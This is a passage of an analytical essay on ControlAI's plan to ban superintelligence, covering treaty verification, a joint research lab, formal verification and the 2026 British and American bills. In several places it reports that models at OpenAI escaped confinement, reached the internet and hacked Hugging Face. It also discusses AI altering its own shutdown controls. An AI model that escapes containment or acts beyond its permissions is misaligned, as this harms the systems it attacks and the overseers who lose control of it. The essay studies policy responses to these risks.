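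Iran is a harder test of the nuclear system. Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear programme in June 2025, and analysts were still asking afterwards whether Iran would rebuild it, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. On 9 September it agreed to resume, while threatening to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, 2026). The IAEA could not force Iran to let it back in. An AI commission on the same model would be unable to inspect a country's data centres when that country had the most to hide.

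Miotti could fairly answer that Iran supports his main argument, that "the alternative to cooperation is war". If superintelligence would kill everyone wherever it was built, a government that understood this would have to stop other countries from building it, by agreement or by force. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but using force against a country that has them risks nuclear war, and Miotti sees no way for one country to take control of all the others without a conflict. In their launch post, Miotti and colleagues likewise call for a response that countries coordinate, rather than one that a single country imposes on the rest.

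The argument works only for governments that already accept its premise. Others can keep racing without fighting, as America and the Soviet Union did for decades with nuclear weapons. Miotti would say that this race ends in extinction, but a government that disagrees won't start a war over it. Some people in America want to win the race first and use the lead for safety research. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a 2025 talk in favour of a global treaty, objects that the lead might allow only a couple of months to solve all the safety problems.

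The same disagreement about risk explains why states might cheat. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 points and counts extinction as a loss of 1,000. Racing looks worthwhile to that government if it estimates the risk of extinction from racing at less than 100/1,100, or about 9%. If it estimates the risk at 5%, the expected gain is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000, or 45 points. Now suppose that a country caught cheating has its project stopped and faces sanctions, which the government counts as a loss of 30 points. With a 71% chance of getting caught, the government loses about 8 points on average by cheating. With a 14% chance, it gains about 34.

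A government that fully shared Miotti's view would not cheat even without inspectors, so verification is mostly for sceptical governments. The sanctions also have to be severe enough to deter cheating. Large countries can withstand heavy sanctions, and the study of China's likely behaviour argued that they will have less to lose as they learn to make their own chips.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the AI Futures Project's Plan A, discusses a harsher deterrent in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Under "mutually assured compute destruction", each side would threaten to destroy the other's computers. This would combine cooperation and force in one system, whereas Miotti treats them as alternatives. It might deter a sceptical government better than trade sanctions would, but a false alarm could start the war that the treaty was meant to prevent.

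### GUARD and the offer to smaller states

The plan's joint laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), gives countries a reason to join. Miotti compares it to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that many European countries share. GUARD would do the riskiest and potentially most useful AI research under the kind of security that governments use for military secrets, and it could go further than private companies. Member countries would receive the results once GUARD had shown them to be safe.

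*Taking control* proposed an earlier version of the idea, a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Scholefield and colleagues report that only this consortium would have been allowed to develop models above 10²⁴ FLOP. In the interview, Miotti didn't give an equivalent figure for GUARD or say whether it could use AI to improve AI. If it could, the world's most advanced AI would be improving itself in one guarded building. There would be no pressure from competitors, but all the other dangers that led ControlAI to propose the ban would remain. If GUARD couldn't use AI this way, a country that secretly broke the ban might overtake it.

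When an audience member at Wood's webinar asked about doing AI experiments under military-style security, as some biomedical researchers do, Wood answered that supposedly secure biological laboratories have a long history of leaks and that some AIs might escape any confinement. He said it would therefore be better to forbid certain experiments until their safety was clear. The escapes at OpenAI in 2026 strengthen his objection. GUARD would probably have better security than a company, but it would also hold more dangerous models.

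A joint laboratory would also concentrate power. Miotti accepts that whoever controls AI that can automate much of the world's labour will have enormous economic and military power, and he presents GUARD as a way to commit in advance to sharing that power. For the commitment to be credible, members would need a legal right to the results. Otherwise the countries that host and pay for GUARD could later decide that a result was too dangerous to share.

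Docker raised the example of Nigeria, which might expect to grow faster outside the treaty by using powerful models without restrictions. Miotti replied that Nigeria faces the same risk of extinction as everyone else, and that members would get GUARD's technology to automate work and solve scientific problems. Docker then asked whether Nigeria would really receive it, since so much of this research could also be used to do harm. Miotti agreed that misuse would remain a problem even if scientists learned to control AI. A much more powerful AlphaFold, covering most of chemistry and biology, would not harm anyone on its own, but people could misuse it to help create new pathogens. GUARD would therefore release only research that it had shown to be safe, and might give some of it only to member governments.

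This offer is weaker for Nigeria than it first appears. The country can now download a model only a few months behind the best ones, free and without permission. Under the treaty it might lose access to future models of that kind and receive in exchange whatever a foreign laboratory decided was safe to share. But Nigeria has no company close to building superintelligence, so the limits on training would do it little direct harm.

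The treaty needs Nigeria's signature mainly so that companies can't move their forbidden data centres there. A poor country could earn a lot by hosting them, and small states could demand a lot in return for refusing. Guaranteed computing power for hospitals and universities would be a more convincing incentive than a share in discoveries that GUARD hasn't made yet. Wood wants the agreement to guarantee a substantial share of what advanced but passive AI produces to countries that give up some of their own AI ambitions.

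### When two other treaties would take effect

Other proposals use some of the same machinery but start it at a different moment.

| Proposal | What activates the restrictions | What then stops |
|---|---|---|
| A Narrow Path | Governments adopt the red lines | The forbidden kinds of AI; other AI continues, with licences for large models |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | AI safety institutes judge the risks unacceptable | Development of the most advanced AI |
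| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement | The agreement takes effect | Large training runs and dangerous research |

Scholefield and colleagues end their review by proposing a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would require strict oversight of models above a computing threshold, including audits of the model, the company's information security and how the company is run. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* explains that a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks, including loss of control, became unacceptable. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated could sign the treaty and expect that the pause would never happen.

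Its weakness is that somebody has to recognise the right moment. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that its tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. They also discuss Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe, but one which passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is different from helping an amateur make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests that would persuade a sceptical politician, such as a randomised trial of whether amateurs do better with a model's help. Under the Conditional Treaty, the institutes would need tests like that before the emergency.

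The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would not wait for a verdict. MIRI's *Summary* of its agreement describes superintelligence as a coordination problem: nobody benefits from building a machine that goes out of control, but the useful AI along the way tempts everyone. The related draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website sets thresholds of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and its notes consider allowing some runs above the higher threshold under an international agency's supervision. ControlAI's brief starts to require a licence at ten times that higher threshold. The agreement also restricts research, whereas ControlAI leaves research to human scientists.

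Starting at once avoids the problem of judging when AI has become too dangerous, but it requires more of the countries that sign. In the preamble to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the signatories say they are alarmed by the prospect that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people". A government that put the chance of this at 10% might want the treaty but find it hard to sign one containing that statement.

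ControlAI's plan falls between MIRI's agreement and a pause that depends on a test. Its prohibitions apply immediately, as MIRI's do, but ordinary AI development can continue. This makes it more attractive to governments than MIRI's agreement and more reliable than the pause, if regulators can tell forbidden from permitted research. Countries could check each other's compliance with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP much more easily than with a ban on one model considerably helping another.

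### A science of intelligence

Phase 2 is meant to solve the scientific problems that the earlier phases work around. Its first project is to measure intelligence. Miotti says people can see that a flower does more than a rock, and a mouse more than a flower, but nobody can say where a given AI belongs on that scale. He thinks the study of temperature began similarly, when people put one hand in cold water and the other in hot and wrote down how different they felt. Researchers could start by comparing AI systems with remote workers on the same tasks, note exactly where the systems fail, and gradually build a theory from the results.

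Miotti criticizes the machine learning field for working in the wrong order. For ten years, researchers made crude tests, developers trained their systems to beat them, and everyone moved on to new tests without learning much about why the systems had improved. Even the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, lost its importance once machines could pass it. Miotti would take their success seriously and look for an explanation.

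Docker called the project very ambitious, since such a science would have to compare a squirrel, a person and a future AI. It may also be harder than measuring temperature was. Temperature is a single quantity because two objects left in contact settle at the same temperature, and a thermometer then gives the same reading for both. Intelligence may have no equivalent property. In mid-2026, the best models could break into well-protected computer systems but still failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A single number for "intelligence" would hide this difference, which matters to a regulator.

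Phase 2 might still succeed if it produced a long list of abilities, each with its own scale and a theory that predicted it. That would be enough for most safety decisions. But Miotti hopes to find the level at which AI becomes uncontrollable and stop a safe distance below it. With many separate scales, that would require finding many such levels and knowing how they combine.

### AI that is safe by design

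The second project is to build AI whose behaviour engineers can specify and prove in advance. Engineers already do this for some military helicopter and nuclear software, using formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program follows its specification. Miotti admits this is slow and expensive. He would begin by proving properties of the most important components under stated assumptions, for example that the AI has a certain amount of computing power and no internet connection.

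Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, which Miotti mentioned as an example, combines a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model predicts what will happen if the AI takes a certain action, and the specification states which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier tries to prove that, according to the world model, the action will meet the specification or the probability of breaking it is below some limit ε. Ink & Switch, a research group working on these ideas, considers supply chains an ideal place to test them, because the decisions depend on one another and mistakes are costly. Its examples include an industrial gas supplier, a truck fleet and a semiconductor factory.

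If a truck needs 90 litres of fuel for a journey and the specification requires it to arrive with 10 litres left, a verifier can reject any plan that starts with less than 100 litres, but it can't account for a road closure that the world model left out. That may be tolerable for trucks, because somebody can phone the depot. A general AI acting on the open internet would need a world model that included people, other AI systems and unforeseen attacks, and nobody knows how to make such a model.

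The work is still at the research stage. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* raises the questions of how people and AI could write and review formal specifications together, and how to apply the results to areas like hardware security and software verification. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, which names ControlAI's Sophie Toura among many others, still treats specification and verification as research priorities.

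Miotti and Docker hoped for a narrow system that would do for proofs about software what AlphaFold did for proteins, and Miotti pointed to DeepMind's AlphaProof as an early success. AI systems have since become extremely good at writing proofs that a computer can check, but much of the progress came from general-purpose models, the kind the plan would restrict. Better proof-writing helps with the verifier but hardly at all with the specification, and a perfect proof that a system meets the wrong specification doesn't make the system safe.

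### What would have to be shown before the restrictions ended

Neither the plan's executive summary nor Miotti's interview includes a test for when the restrictions could end, and the 20 years are only a minimum. According to the summary, Phase 2 can begin once governments have prevented rogue superintelligence and established a stable international system.

The plan might succeed without the restrictions ever ending. Miotti's goal for Phase 2 is transformative AI that remains a tool, which he distinguishes from superintelligence. A developer that could prove the limits of such a tool would satisfy the ban on unbounded AI, and a regulator could license the tool without lifting any of the restrictions. The ban on superintelligence could then be permanent. But the summary's stated aim is only to prevent superintelligence "for the next 20 years", and governments would want to know whether they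 were agreeing to a permanent ban or a 20-year one.

Two other writers come closer to an exit rule. Keep the Future Human would let the international agency lower the computing limit as algorithms improve, or raise it if that is safe, and suggests provable safety guarantees as the standard. Wood would begin with a pause on superintelligence. If the science of intelligence then went well, one carefully supervised global organisation could be allowed to continue, and if it went badly, the pause would extend to all major improvements in AI. His rule has the advantage of working in both directions, though he doesn't define "well" or "badly".

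The plan's reasoning suggests that a test for relaxing the restrictions would require scientists to predict a new model's dangerous abilities before training it, and to be right repeatedly. Engineers would also need to show that the model stayed within its limits even when it was more capable than expected, and that people could stop it. Other countries would need enough access to check all this themselves, or they would treat the first relaxation as the start of a new race.

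Scientists would need 59 correct forecasts in a row to be 95% confident that their forecasts fail for fewer than one model in 20, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. If GUARD trained three new models a year, that would take almost 20 years. It could go faster by using smaller models, but success with those would be weaker evidence about models more capable than any GUARD has built, for which the forecasts matter most. One failure in 20 would also be far too many if a single failure could kill everyone, so scientists would need a theory that supports the forecasts as well as a record of success.

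Negotiators should agree on the test for relaxing the restrictions before signing, while nobody knows which country would gain from relaxing them. If they waited until the restrictions had been in place for 15 years, a government whose laboratory was ready to go further would want an easier test than its rivals would, and the commission would have no agreed text to hold them to.

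## How the plan was received and what became of it

No government was negotiating such a treaty when ControlAI published the plan in October 2024. The plan's first readers were mostly people who already worried about AI. On LessWrong, one reader checked the introduction's claims and another disputed the self-improvement ban. Miotti explained the plan at length on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, whose executive director, Anthony Aguirre, has since endorsed ControlAI's campaign. Wood's webinar in November 2024 and Apart Research's contest in June 2025 reached a similar audience.

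Outside that circle the plan drew little attention. No government or leading AI company seems to have published a reply. They had little reason to answer a small campaign group's plan that no legislator had turned into a bill, so their silence is weak evidence that they thought it was wrong.

In spring 2025 a panel of experts that included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell reported to a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly. According to *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025), the panel recommended a convention that could contain red lines, licences and joint research facilities for riskier work. It also recommended studying whether the UN should have an AGI agency, perhaps modelled on the IAEA. These recommendations are close to Phase 1 of ControlAI's plan. But Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues had proposed similar measures in 2024, and the resemblance doesn't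 show that anyone on the panel had read *A Narrow Path*. Wood welcomed the report but doubts that the General Assembly will ever pay enough attention to the subject.

### The Direct Institutional Plan

By early 2025 ControlAI was taking its case directly to lawmakers. It describes its Direct Institutional Plan as having two steps. The first is to write policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. The second is to inform everyone involved in democratic decisions, including civil servants and journalists, and persuade them to take a position on those policies. Anyone in any country can follow the plan independently.

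ControlAI's staff brief lawmakers about the risk of extinction and collect signatures for a short public statement. The group also helps the public write to their representatives, and says that thousands of these messages are part of the reason lawmakers signed.

ControlAI chose this method because it thought other groups' plans left out the hardest part. Its main example was METR, the non-profit that later studied Anthropic. In ControlAI's account, an organisation like METR improves its tests until they catch an AI doing something very dangerous, then tells a government or a company and hopes that somebody acts. The company can ignore the warning. This is a fair criticism of testing on its own, but ControlAI's campaign also depends on other people at the last step, because a parliament has to pass any bill it drafts.

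The pilot campaign in Britain won more than 20 supporters in less than three months, and ControlAI's *Our Campaign* soon reported 24 "MPs and Officials". The count had passed 90 by November 2025. By August 2026 it was over 125 in Britain, with another 30 or more in Canada, according to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*. The British supporters include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and the MPs Anneliese Dodds and John Whittingdale. The two houses of Parliament have about 1,400 members, so fewer than one in ten have signed. Growth has slowed, from nearly 70 new names during most of 2025 to about 35 in the next nine months.

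ControlAI says that more than one in three of the lawmakers it briefed during the pilot gave their support. By August 2026 it had briefed over 400 lawmakers in Britain, America, Canada and Germany, and had about 155 supporters in Britain and Canada. That is a similar share, though the comparison is inexact because the 155 excludes any American or German supporters. The similar shares suggest that the campaign grew mainly by holding more meetings. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the invitation, so the share of Parliament willing to sign is probably below a third.

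### What the supporters signed

The statement, which dw2 reproduced in May 2025, is three paragraphs long. In the first, the signatories note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called for the world to make the risk of extinction a priority. In the second, they contrast specialised AI, which helps science and the economy, with superintelligent AI, which "would compromise national and global security". In the third, they make their only request, that Britain deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

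Because the promise came from Labour's own 2024 election manifesto, the statement was easy for a Labour MP to sign. It doesn't call for a ban on superintelligence or on AI that improves AI, and it contains no licences, treaty or 20-year period. Compulsory testing before release or a duty to report accidents would count as binding regulation, so someone could sign the statement and, without contradiction, oppose every ban in *A Narrow Path*.

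Alex Sobel, the MP who introduced ControlAI's bill, correctly says on the website PoliticsHome that he has joined over 125 parliamentarians who recognise superintelligence as a security threat and support ControlAI's call for binding regulation. He doesn't claim that they all support his bill.

### The British bill

By January 2026 the campaign had reached the House of Lords. Opening a debate on 29 January, the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked what the government would do about an international moratorium on superintelligence, and thanked ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026). One speaker pointed to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which over 98% of countries have ratified. The same speaker cited Mary Warnock's committee on in vitro fertilisation, according to Westminster Brief. The committee proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos in the laboratory, long before scientists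 could keep them that long. The precedent shows that a country can set a limit in advance and that others may copy it. But the embryo rule works because it sets a clear number of days, and there is no equivalent number for superintelligence.

The government answered that week that people were still debating how to define superintelligence and whether it was achievable (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). On 3 February Lord Leong, a government whip, told the Lords that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, which would significantly affect the economy and national security (Hansard, 2026). Both times, the government pointed to the AI Security Institute, which tests models but cannot forbid them. When peers asked about AI legislation in July, the government offered a "regulation for growth Bill" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

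Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September (UK Parliament, 2026) under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a few minutes to argue for a new law. He told MPs that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command", Pinsent Masons reported.

ControlAI's published draft defines an AI system as superintelligent if it could seriously damage Britain's security because it can neutralise, get round or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition addresses the government's complaint that nobody agrees what superintelligence is, and it avoids having to measure intelligence. But a court would have to predict the outcome of a conflict that has never happened. The definition also depends little on how general a system's abilities are. A system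 that outperformed every living scientist but posed no threat to the state would not be superintelligent, whereas a narrow hacking program that could cripple the intelligence services' computers might be.

The government refused to support the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. Figueiredo reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that the government was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks.

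Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service and politicians from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government repeated that the bill was not the right approach.

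The letter is much better evidence of support for a ban than the statement, because it names a particular bill. ControlAI's draft of that bill includes life sentences for automated AI research. But even if everyone who signed the letter also supports the wider campaign, around 50 of the campaign's 125 supporters have not signed in support of the ban.

Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, for Friday 13 November. Bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule have low priority on Fridays, and if time runs out, a single MP can block one by calling out "object". The Welsh MP Ben Lake then secured a debate for 19 November. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described it as the first in the Commons chamber on that subject. If that is right, MPs did not debate Sobel's bill on 13 November.

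Lake planned to ask the government to restrict "runaway machine intelligence", introduce binding rules for the most powerful systems and lead international talks through the G20. A debate of this kind does not change the law. Burnham had already said that Britain was "uniquely positioned" to broker international cooperation on AI, so the government was already partly receptive to Lake's request. It seems willing to talk to other countries about the danger, but not to pass ControlAI's ban at home first.

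### The American bills

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, announced his own bill on 3 September, five days before Sobel introduced his. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His partner in the House of Representatives is Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus.

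Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid superintelligence. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Like ControlAI's draft, the bill would direct the government to pursue international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office.

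The summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a low threshold for superintelligence. A system qualifies if its capabilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, if someone could easily modify it to reach that level, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. ControlAI would classify a system that only matches human performance as AGI, not superintelligence. OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as AGI, Axios reported. If it does qualify, the permanent ban would cover a model that has already been released.

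The bill would also forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, including hacking and the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Del Schlangen notes in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, that the sponsors' own press release describes current models as able to hack computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". By the sponsors' own account, the bill would therefore outlaw systems that leading companies already have. Read literally, the ban on possession would also apply to a student who had downloaded a capable enough model.

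Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. ControlAI's British draft also covers recklessness in its offence of developing superintelligence, and that seems the right standard for a danger that companies would mostly create by accident. The breadth of the traits is the better objection. A person can be reckless only about something the law describes clearly, and the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it.

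The Human Control Over AI Act, proposed by Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, is closer to the plan's first condition. It would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core goals, containment or shutdown controls without permission. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity. The agency would license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors inside every leading laboratory would report to the agency, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Employees who disabled a kill switch or a containment system could face prosecution, and companies would have to buy extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

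| | The plan, as Miotti explains it | ControlAI's British draft | Sanders–Casar bill | Khanna's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | AI smarter than people across general tasks | AI that could defeat the state's authorities | AI that matches or exceeds people across broad tasks, or could disempower humanity | No separate ban announced |
| AI improving AI | Forbidden if the help is considerable | A crime unless a person approves each material stage | Forbids systems with the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Forbidden until an agency approves it |
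| Duration | At least 20 years | No end date | Permanent for superintelligence; the pause ends once rules exist | Until safeguards exist and the agency approves |
| Penalties | Lost licences, prosecution, dissolved companies | Up to life in prison; fines of up to 10% of turnover or £18 million, whichever is greater | Up to 20 years in prison in some cases | Criminal penalties, length not announced |

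Khanna's is the most practical of the three bills for a company that uses AI in its research, because an agency could approve some practices and refuse others. For example, it could let a model grade another model's answers but forbid a model from running a whole research programme. The bill's effect would depend almost entirely on how the agency defined recursive self-improvement. By late September Khanna had shared only a summary, so it wasn't clear whether the law would define the term.

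None of these bills has become law. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats won both houses in November, which should make it easier to get a hearing, but President Trump could veto any bill that passes. Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, and in September he told the UN General Assembly that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence".

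Casar has already moved towards a smaller bill. In early November he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, and in an interview released on 11 November he proposed a "skinny bill" against it for the new Congress, Reason reported. He thought it might attract some Republicans. Such a bill would enact one of the plan's four conditions on its own. That may be the easiest way to get a ban through Congress, but by Miotti's reasoning no single condition works without the others.

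### How much of this ControlAI caused

ControlAI's influence in Britain is well documented. It drafted Sobel's bill, contributed to his earlier amendment on shutting down data centres, supported Lord Hunt and published the letter to Burnham. Parliament would almost certainly not have had this bill in September 2026 without ControlAI.

The evidence of ControlAI's influence is weaker in America. ControlAI says it has written a draft bill for the United States and is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. The Sanders–Casar bill also shares some distinctive vocabulary with ControlAI's documents. In 2025, ControlAI was already calling automated AI research and hacking "superintelligence precursors", and its British draft regulates "ASI precursor skills". The American bill forbids any "superintelligence precursor characteristic" and lists AI research and hacking among them.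 The resemblance is strong, and somebody on the sponsors' staff may well have read ControlAI's material, but its influence on the bill is not documented. Cappelletti quotes several of the bill's supporters without mentioning ControlAI, and many AI safety researchers worry about the same two abilities.

Khanna says he based his bill on talks with AI safety non-profits, including METR, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research. ControlAI is not among the three he names, though it may also have spoken to him.

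METR's part in this is awkward for ControlAI, which had used METR as its example of a plan that stops too early. Casar posted "Ban RSI" one day after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's speedup, though the timing doesn't prove that he was reacting to it. ControlAI was probably too quick to dismiss testing as a route to legislation, since METR advised one congressman and published timely evidence for another, and lawmakers who want to ban something need to know whether it is happening.

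Events may have mattered more than any organisation. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, connects the British and American bills with growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face only weeks before. But ControlAI had more than 90 British supporters before that attack, and its campaign seems to have prepared a group of politicians who knew what they wanted to propose when the news created an opportunity.

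### Objections, and ControlAI's answers

One objection to any national ban is that the work would move to another country. ControlAI's British draft applies only where a substantial part of the work takes place in Britain or someone there directs it. Google DeepMind's researchers in London would have to obey it, but OpenAI's in San Francisco would not. Google could respond by transferring a project to California. Britain would then lose jobs, and the world would be about as close to superintelligence as before.

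ControlAI answers that international rules need some countries to act first, and that each country that does makes a global restriction more likely. This is reasonable for Britain, which could gain influence as a mediator and has relatively little AI development to lose. The argument is harder to apply to the United States, where opponents say China would keep developing AI while American companies paused. ControlAI's own writers Leahy and Alfour used the same reasoning against an American ban on new data centres. Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. But that treaty required both sides to remove weapons, whereas the Sanders–Casar pause would begin in America even if China had not agreed to one.

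In his survey of AI safety strategies on dw2, Wood gives two general arguments against a pause. Governments would have to cooperate to an apparently impossible degree for an implausibly long time, and the restrictions would hold back tools that might help cure cancer or slow climate change. He answers that "passive" AI, kept below superintelligence, could supply most of those benefits, and that states would cooperate once they saw the race as suicidal. ControlAI's statement for lawmakers similarly distinguishes specialised from superintelligent AI. But a regulator would have to decide about today's best models, which are neither, so the distinction is less useful in practice than it sounds in a briefing.

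Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk have all called for more government oversight of AI, which falls far short of supporting a ban. Some employees of AI companies go further. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, as did Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. Scholz said he was not speaking for his employer.

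Other critics accept the danger but want restrictions to wait for evidence. They include the LessWrong commenter who preferred reactive policy and the researchers who proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Miotti (2026) argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". He made the argument on 23 September, the day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill and three days after a model at OpenAI reached the internet.

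The events of 2026 give him some support, since no government has passed a ban after the escapes at OpenAI, which suggests that warnings don't reliably lead to action. But politicians introduced their boldest bills within weeks of those incidents, so warnings do seem to change what they will propose. ControlAI's complaint about METR, that detection without enforcement is not enough, doesn't apply to the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which includes enforcement. However, the treaty still depends on somebody recognising the emergency in time.

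### What ControlAI asks for now

*A Narrow Path* proposed four safety conditions, three kinds of licence, a treaty, a commission and a laboratory. ControlAI's website now leads with one request, to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. The British draft is more detailed but still leaves out much of the plan.

| Part of the plan | What became of it in the British draft |
|---|---|
| No AIs improving AIs | Kept, but legal if a person approves each material stage |
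| No environmental breakout | No separate rule; independent hacking skill brings restrictions |
| No unbounded AIs | Compulsory precautions replace safety cases |
| Limit on general intelligence | A ban on AI that could defeat the state's authorities |
| Licences | None; large providers report who uses their computing power |
| At least 20 years | No end date |
| Treaty | Kept, as a duty on the government to seek one |
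| Commission and GUARD | Neither appears, though a treaty should provide for inspections |

The loss of safety cases matters most. Once a company has taken the prescribed precautions, the state has to prove a crime, which makes the law far easier on today's companies. It would also let a developer lawfully release a model whose limits nobody understood, as long as its work had not been reckless. The draft presumes risk when a dangerous skill improves, but this only partly makes up for the loss of safety cases.

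The draft also drops "found systems" and defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. This definition is based on what the software does rather than how it was made, so inspectors would not have to decide whether an automated search through programs counts as training. It is no narrower, however, and would still include most of what people now call AI.

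ControlAI has also kept changing its definition of superintelligence. *The Direct Institutional Plan* compares AI with the intelligence of all humanity. According to ControlAI, Sobel's amendment of March 2026 defined it as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The group's website now describes AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". The later definitions focus more on power and security than on intelligence, which suits politicians who are used to thinking about threats to the state. They also make it harder to tell which system would qualify first, because a model's power depends on its access to money, computers and people as well as on its abilities.

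Leaving out the 20 years settles one ambiguity in the plan, since the British ban would continue until Parliament repealed it. Leaving out the laboratory, GUARD, creates a new problem, because it was the plan's main reward for countries that joined the treaty and the draft has nothing like it. The draft says only that a treaty should let members take measures "to induce the accession of non-parties", which could mean rewards or sanctions.

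The draft would require the government to hold, or help to hold, a ministerial meeting on superintelligence at least once every six months. The meeting would have to involve the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, America, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and the government could invite other countries if the Home Secretary thought it appropriate. Four of the five have no company near the front of the AI race, unless Google DeepMind counts as British. Wood thinks no agreement can work without China, but the draft would let the Home Secretary leave China out.
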